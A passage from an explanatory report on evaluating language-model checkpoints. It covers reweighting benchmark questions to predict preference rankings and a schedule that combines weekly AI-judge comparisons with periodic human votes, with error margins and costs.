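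ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

to a total and looks for the weights that make the total smallest. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty for a single vote, except that each strength now has to come from the answers to benchmark questions.

The data covered 4,576 models and about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. Weights learned from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters ranked 78% of pairs of larger models correctly for helpfulness, compared with 67.5% for the best single task and 54% for the unweighted total, which is barely better than guessing. With a different target for helpfulness, the reweighted test ranked only 62% of pairs correctly, no better than the best single task. The method needs questions that already relate to the preference.

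The "right order" came from reward models, so the study doesn't show that reweighted benchmarks predict human votes. A good result also required roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The most informative group of about 20 models was enough, but the researchers could identify that group only afterwards. The method gets more than a fifth of pairs wrong among thousands of varied models, so it is unlikely to order two neighbouring checkpoints reliably. It could still give an early warning at almost no extra cost, since the team has the answers anyway.

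### Quick checks every week, people every few weeks

The AlpacaEval project recommends its test for frequent comparisons during development but advises against replacing people with it for decisions such as a release. The calculations for the team with weekly checkpoints suggest a similar division between automatic judges and human votes.

Each Monday the team can run its tests with answer keys and have AI judges compare the new checkpoint directly with the previous one on 2,000 prompts that it keeps out of training. The judges should come from at least two companies, and none of them should have supplied the reward during training. They should see each pair of answers in both orders, and the team should correct their results for length. With 2,000 decided comparisons, the margin of error is about ±15 rating points. That gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point drop but isn't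 precise enough to confirm a 5-point gain. The team should therefore use the result to reject changes that make the model worse, and otherwise rely on its reasons for making each change.

After five weeks, the expected gain is 25 points. Detecting that in direct battles takes about 1,500 decided votes, or 2,000 comparisons including ties. At 50 cents each, this costs about $1,000, instead of $25,000 for each weekly human test. The votes should come from several hundred people. The team can then compare the lead in the human votes with the lead the judges gave for the same pair. If the judges gave 60 points and people gave 10, the recent changes probably suit the judges more than they suit people, and the team should read the answers on which the two disagree. It can also use the human votes to correct the judges' estimate, as prediction-powered methods do.

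In Arena's test, AutoEval was reliable only for large gaps between models, which supports using an automatic judge for those gaps. *RewardBench 2* found a poor link between reward-model scores and training results, which is a reason to have people judge the trained model itself. None of these studies followed a team that kept to such a schedule for months, so the five-week interval is based on a calculation from votes. It would be shorter for a team that improves faster.

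Frick and colleagues divided their work in a similar way. Reward models graded 128,000 answers for training, a job that would have taken Chatbot Arena's voters months, and people voted only on the nine finished models.
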